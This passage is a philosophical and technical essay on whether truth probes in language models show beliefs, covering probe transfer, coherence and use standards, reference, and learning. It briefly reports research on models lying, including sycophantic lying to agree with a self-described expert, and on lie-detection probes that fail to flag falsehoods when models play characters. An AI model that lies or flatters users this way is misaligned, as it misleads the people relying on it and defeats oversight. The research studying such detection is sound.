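Two papers seem to disagree about whether probes transfer between tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) found that probes didn't transfer between very different tasks, and concluded that models probably have several separate "geometries of truth". But *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained on simple facts generally did better on a set of exam questions than probes trained on the exam questions themselves.

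Newer work suggests that both results can be right, because whether a probe fails on negated statements can depend on the layer it is trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four fairly small models. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every pair is ranked the wrong way round. In the main model, which has 32 layers, probes trained on plain statements about cities scored close to 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10. The same kind of probe did well in the middle layers.

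Statements that required counting were harder to classify, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the model's activity did contain information about whether these statements were true, but the first probe couldn't detect it.

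Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used a larger model and five kinds of truth, including facts about fiction and simple moral judgements. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others. They did little better than chance (about 0.55) on sycophantic lying, in which the model gave up its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. But a single probe trained on all kinds of statement together did well on all of them, including sycophantic lies.

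A probe can detect truth in more than one subject even if the model has no general mark of truth. Suppose one number in the model's state is +1 for true statements about geography, −1 for false ones and 0 for everything else, and another number follows the same pattern for arithmetic. A probe that adds the two numbers will work for both subjects, even if the model never adds them.

Ying and colleagues tested for this by changing a smaller model's activity along different directions and measuring how strongly it preferred right answers to wrong ones. Most directions specific to one subject strengthened this preference, while the general direction weakened it. The effects were small, and the test used only questions of fact. Still, the general direction may be a sum that is useful to researchers but that the model doesn't use.

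Researchers also want probes that can detect when a model is lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 31 models and concluded that current methods can't support confident claims about what models believe.

### The ten per cent myth

Even a probe that worked on every subject might not be tracking truth. Most of the statements used to train probes are either true, widely believed and often written down, or have none of these properties, so a probe could succeed by tracking any of the three.

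"We use only ten per cent of our brains" is false, but people often repeat it. Suppose it appears by itself, and then in the middle of a neurologist's lecture. Different probes should give it different scores:

| What the probe tracks | Sentence by itself | Sentence in the lecture |
|---|---|---|
| truth | low | low |
| what most people say | high | high |
| what is likely to be written | high | low |

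The sentence is unlikely in the lecture because neurologists don't usually say it, although what they say doesn't change what most people say.

If the probe gives a high score in both places, the model might represent popular opinion, or it might represent truth and be mistaken about brains. The state is correct on the first interpretation and a misrepresentation on the second. The frog's response to a pellet raised the same difficulty.

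We could try to distinguish these interpretations by giving the model evidence. Suppose the prompt describes brain scans that show activity in nearly every part of the brain. The scans are evidence that the sentence is false, but they don't change what most people say. If the score falls, and the model's answers to related questions change with it, the state behaves more like a representation of truth. According to Poulis and colleagues, Stefan Schouten and others have found that adding a premise can change a probe's output for the statement that follows.

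A falling score would still not settle the matter, because the state might represent what the writer of this particular text would accept. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility by making models play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight lie-detection probes they tested didn't reliably flag the falsehoods that these characters would believe. A model playing a conspiracy theorist may contain one state for what the character believes and another for what is true, and training a probe on ordinary text doesn't require it to distinguish the two.

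### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an inner state should meet before we call it belief-like:

1. Accuracy. The state should usually be right about simple, settled questions that the model has had a good chance to learn about.
2. Coherence. If the model's state marks a statement as true, it should mark the negation as false, and it should treat different ways of saying the same thing alike.
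3. Uniformity. The same method of reading the state should work for different subjects.
4. Use. The model should use the state as one would use a belief, to work out what to print.

They ask for accuracy rather than reasonableness because true beliefs would help explain why models do so many tasks well, and because it's hard to say which false beliefs would be reasonable for something trained on much of the internet.

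We can test coherence without knowing the answer to a question. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but if P(even) is the model's confidence that it does, then we want

P(even) + P(odd) = 1

A state that tracked what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories could also be coherent, so coherence isn't enough by itself.

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use by imagining that we ask a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. Normally it recommends the umbrella. If we push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", it should recommend something else, perhaps the newspaper. But use is generally harder to test for beliefs than for Othello boards. An honest speaker and a liar can share a belief and say opposite things, so we need to know a model's goal to predict how a changed belief will affect its output.

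Meeting the standards is a matter of degree, and a direction can do well on one but badly on another. Ying and colleagues' general direction did best on uniformity and badly on use, while the reverse was true of their directions for particular subjects.

Use seems to deserve more weight than uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a practical requirement, which makes beliefs easier for us to find. The pedestrian who dialled 911 would have believed that someone was hurt even if his brain had stored beliefs about injuries quite differently from beliefs about arithmetic. If a model tracked truth in several separate ways, we would have a good reason to stop looking for one truth direction, but not to deny that the model has any beliefs.

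### From concepts to propositions

A belief has to be about something. In a 2025 paper on "propositional interpretability", the philosopher David Chalmers argued that researchers should look for more than concepts inside AI systems. Williams and colleagues report his complaint that talking generally about "features" hides important differences between kinds of content. A feature might represent an object, such as Paris, or a property, such as being a capital city. Unlike an object or a property, the proposition that Paris is the capital of France is true or false.

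To find a proposition in a language model, we would need to know how the model represents who did what to whom, as well as which concepts it represents. "Brutus killed Caesar" and "Caesar killed Brutus" involve the same two people and the same relation, but only the first is true. A probe that detected only those three concepts would give the same result for both sentences.

We would also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition. Someone can believe, fear or imagine that the house is on fire, or intend to set it on fire. Chalmers wants to identify these attitudes, and he hopes that researchers will one day be able to keep a running log of what a system believes and wants.

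Truth probes address only part of this problem. A researcher chooses a sentence, gives it to the model, and reads a mark for "true" or "false" from the model's internal state. The mark has no truth conditions by itself, just as a tick in the margin means nothing until we know which sentence it is next to. The state has truth conditions only if it combines the mark with a representation of what the sentence is about. The model may also recognise that a sentence is true when shown it, without having stored that proposition beforehand.

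### Can text connect a model to the world?

If a model has only processed text, it isn't obvious how its states could be about Paris rather than the word "Paris". In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. It can manage small talk, but when an islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never come across a stick or a bear.

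Language models can now give sensible advice about bears, so the story is out of date about what such systems can do. But it could still be right about meaning, since good advice might come from knowing a lot about how people use words.

On the other side, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2023 that a model's words can refer to things because of the community they come from. Suppose a woman overhears the name "Ouagadougou" and asks where it is. Her question is about the capital of Burkina Faso, even though she knows nothing about the city, because she is using the name as other people do. Similarly, if two identical models learned from identical texts, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, "water" would refer to H₂O in the first model's sentences and to XYZ in the second's.

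Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill gave a different defence in 2022, emphasising the roles concepts play in relation to one another, which a model could learn from text. This might explain how a model can reason about water, but it can't explain why its states are about H₂O instead of XYZ, since the roles are the same on Earth and Twin Earth.

The argument from the community works best for printed words. A library book about Paris refers to Paris because its author did, and the library needn't represent anything. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald asked in 2024 whether language models are more like libraries or librarians. They pointed out that new names are a challenge for the library view, as Wu (2026) notes in *Map Users and Mapmakers*. If a model invented a name for something nobody had written about, and used it consistently, the name couldn't have inherited its reference from an earlier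 author.

We need a theory of content to determine what a model's inner states represent. Correlation isn't enough, so Landau and Keren suggest looking at what the states do and how training shaped them. Training on text rewards a model for predicting the next word. If people often repeat the myth that we use only ten per cent of our brains, a state that tracks what people write will predict their words better than one that tracks how brains work. This seems to favour the view that the states represent facts about text.

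Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's goal doesn't determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet we keep track of many truths because it helps. Tracking truth might also help a model predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) used a very small model to show one way this could happen. In its training data, true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions.

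This shows how a truth direction could arise without anyone training the model to have one. But if nearly all the texts had contained the same myth, the model would presumably have grouped the myth with the truths. The direction would then match what the texts agreed on, whether or not it was true.

Further training can change this. If a model is rewarded only when the computer program it writes runs or its sum is right, imitating a popular mistake doesn't help. To explain why training kept the state, we would then have to mention the correct answer, not just what people write. On a theory like Shea's, that is a reason to say the state represents something about programs or numbers. So training on text seems able to make a model's *words* refer to things, but the case that its inner states are about the world is stronger when training has corrected them against something other than text.

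### Using a map and making one

Wu argues that even if researchers found an inner state that represents truth and that a model uses in all its answers, few of the other traits we associate with knowing things would follow.

Wu imagines two systems with the same accurate map of six places and the same method of searching it. Both can find the shortest route between any two places, including routes nobody has asked about. Each system then receives a complete report on a different network of six places, covering all fifteen possible connections. One system makes a new map, but the other can't and keeps its old one. No question about the first network would have revealed this difference, because both systems would have answered them all correctly.

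The same is true of learning a rule. A system may classify devices correctly once it is told that the dangerous ones have "a trigger or a gate, and a charge", but be unable to work out that rule from labelled examples, even when only one rule fits the examples. So "the model learned the concept" could describe either ability. Wu adds that a system can learn from examples without being able to choose useful ones, and can learn something without keeping it for the next conversation.

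The edited Othello boards, for instance, don't show that the trained network could learn another game by watching it. Wu doesn't claim that it couldn't, and his imaginary systems don't show what real ones lack. If we knew how a network learned, or had seen it learn several games, we might have good evidence that it could learn another, but that evidence would go beyond the fact that it represents a board.

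A representation of truth would have the same limits. Even if it correctly marked many statements that no researcher had tested, the model might not be able to investigate a new claim or decide which evidence to look for. If it wrongly marked "We use only ten per cent of our brains" as true, the model might have no way to discover the error.
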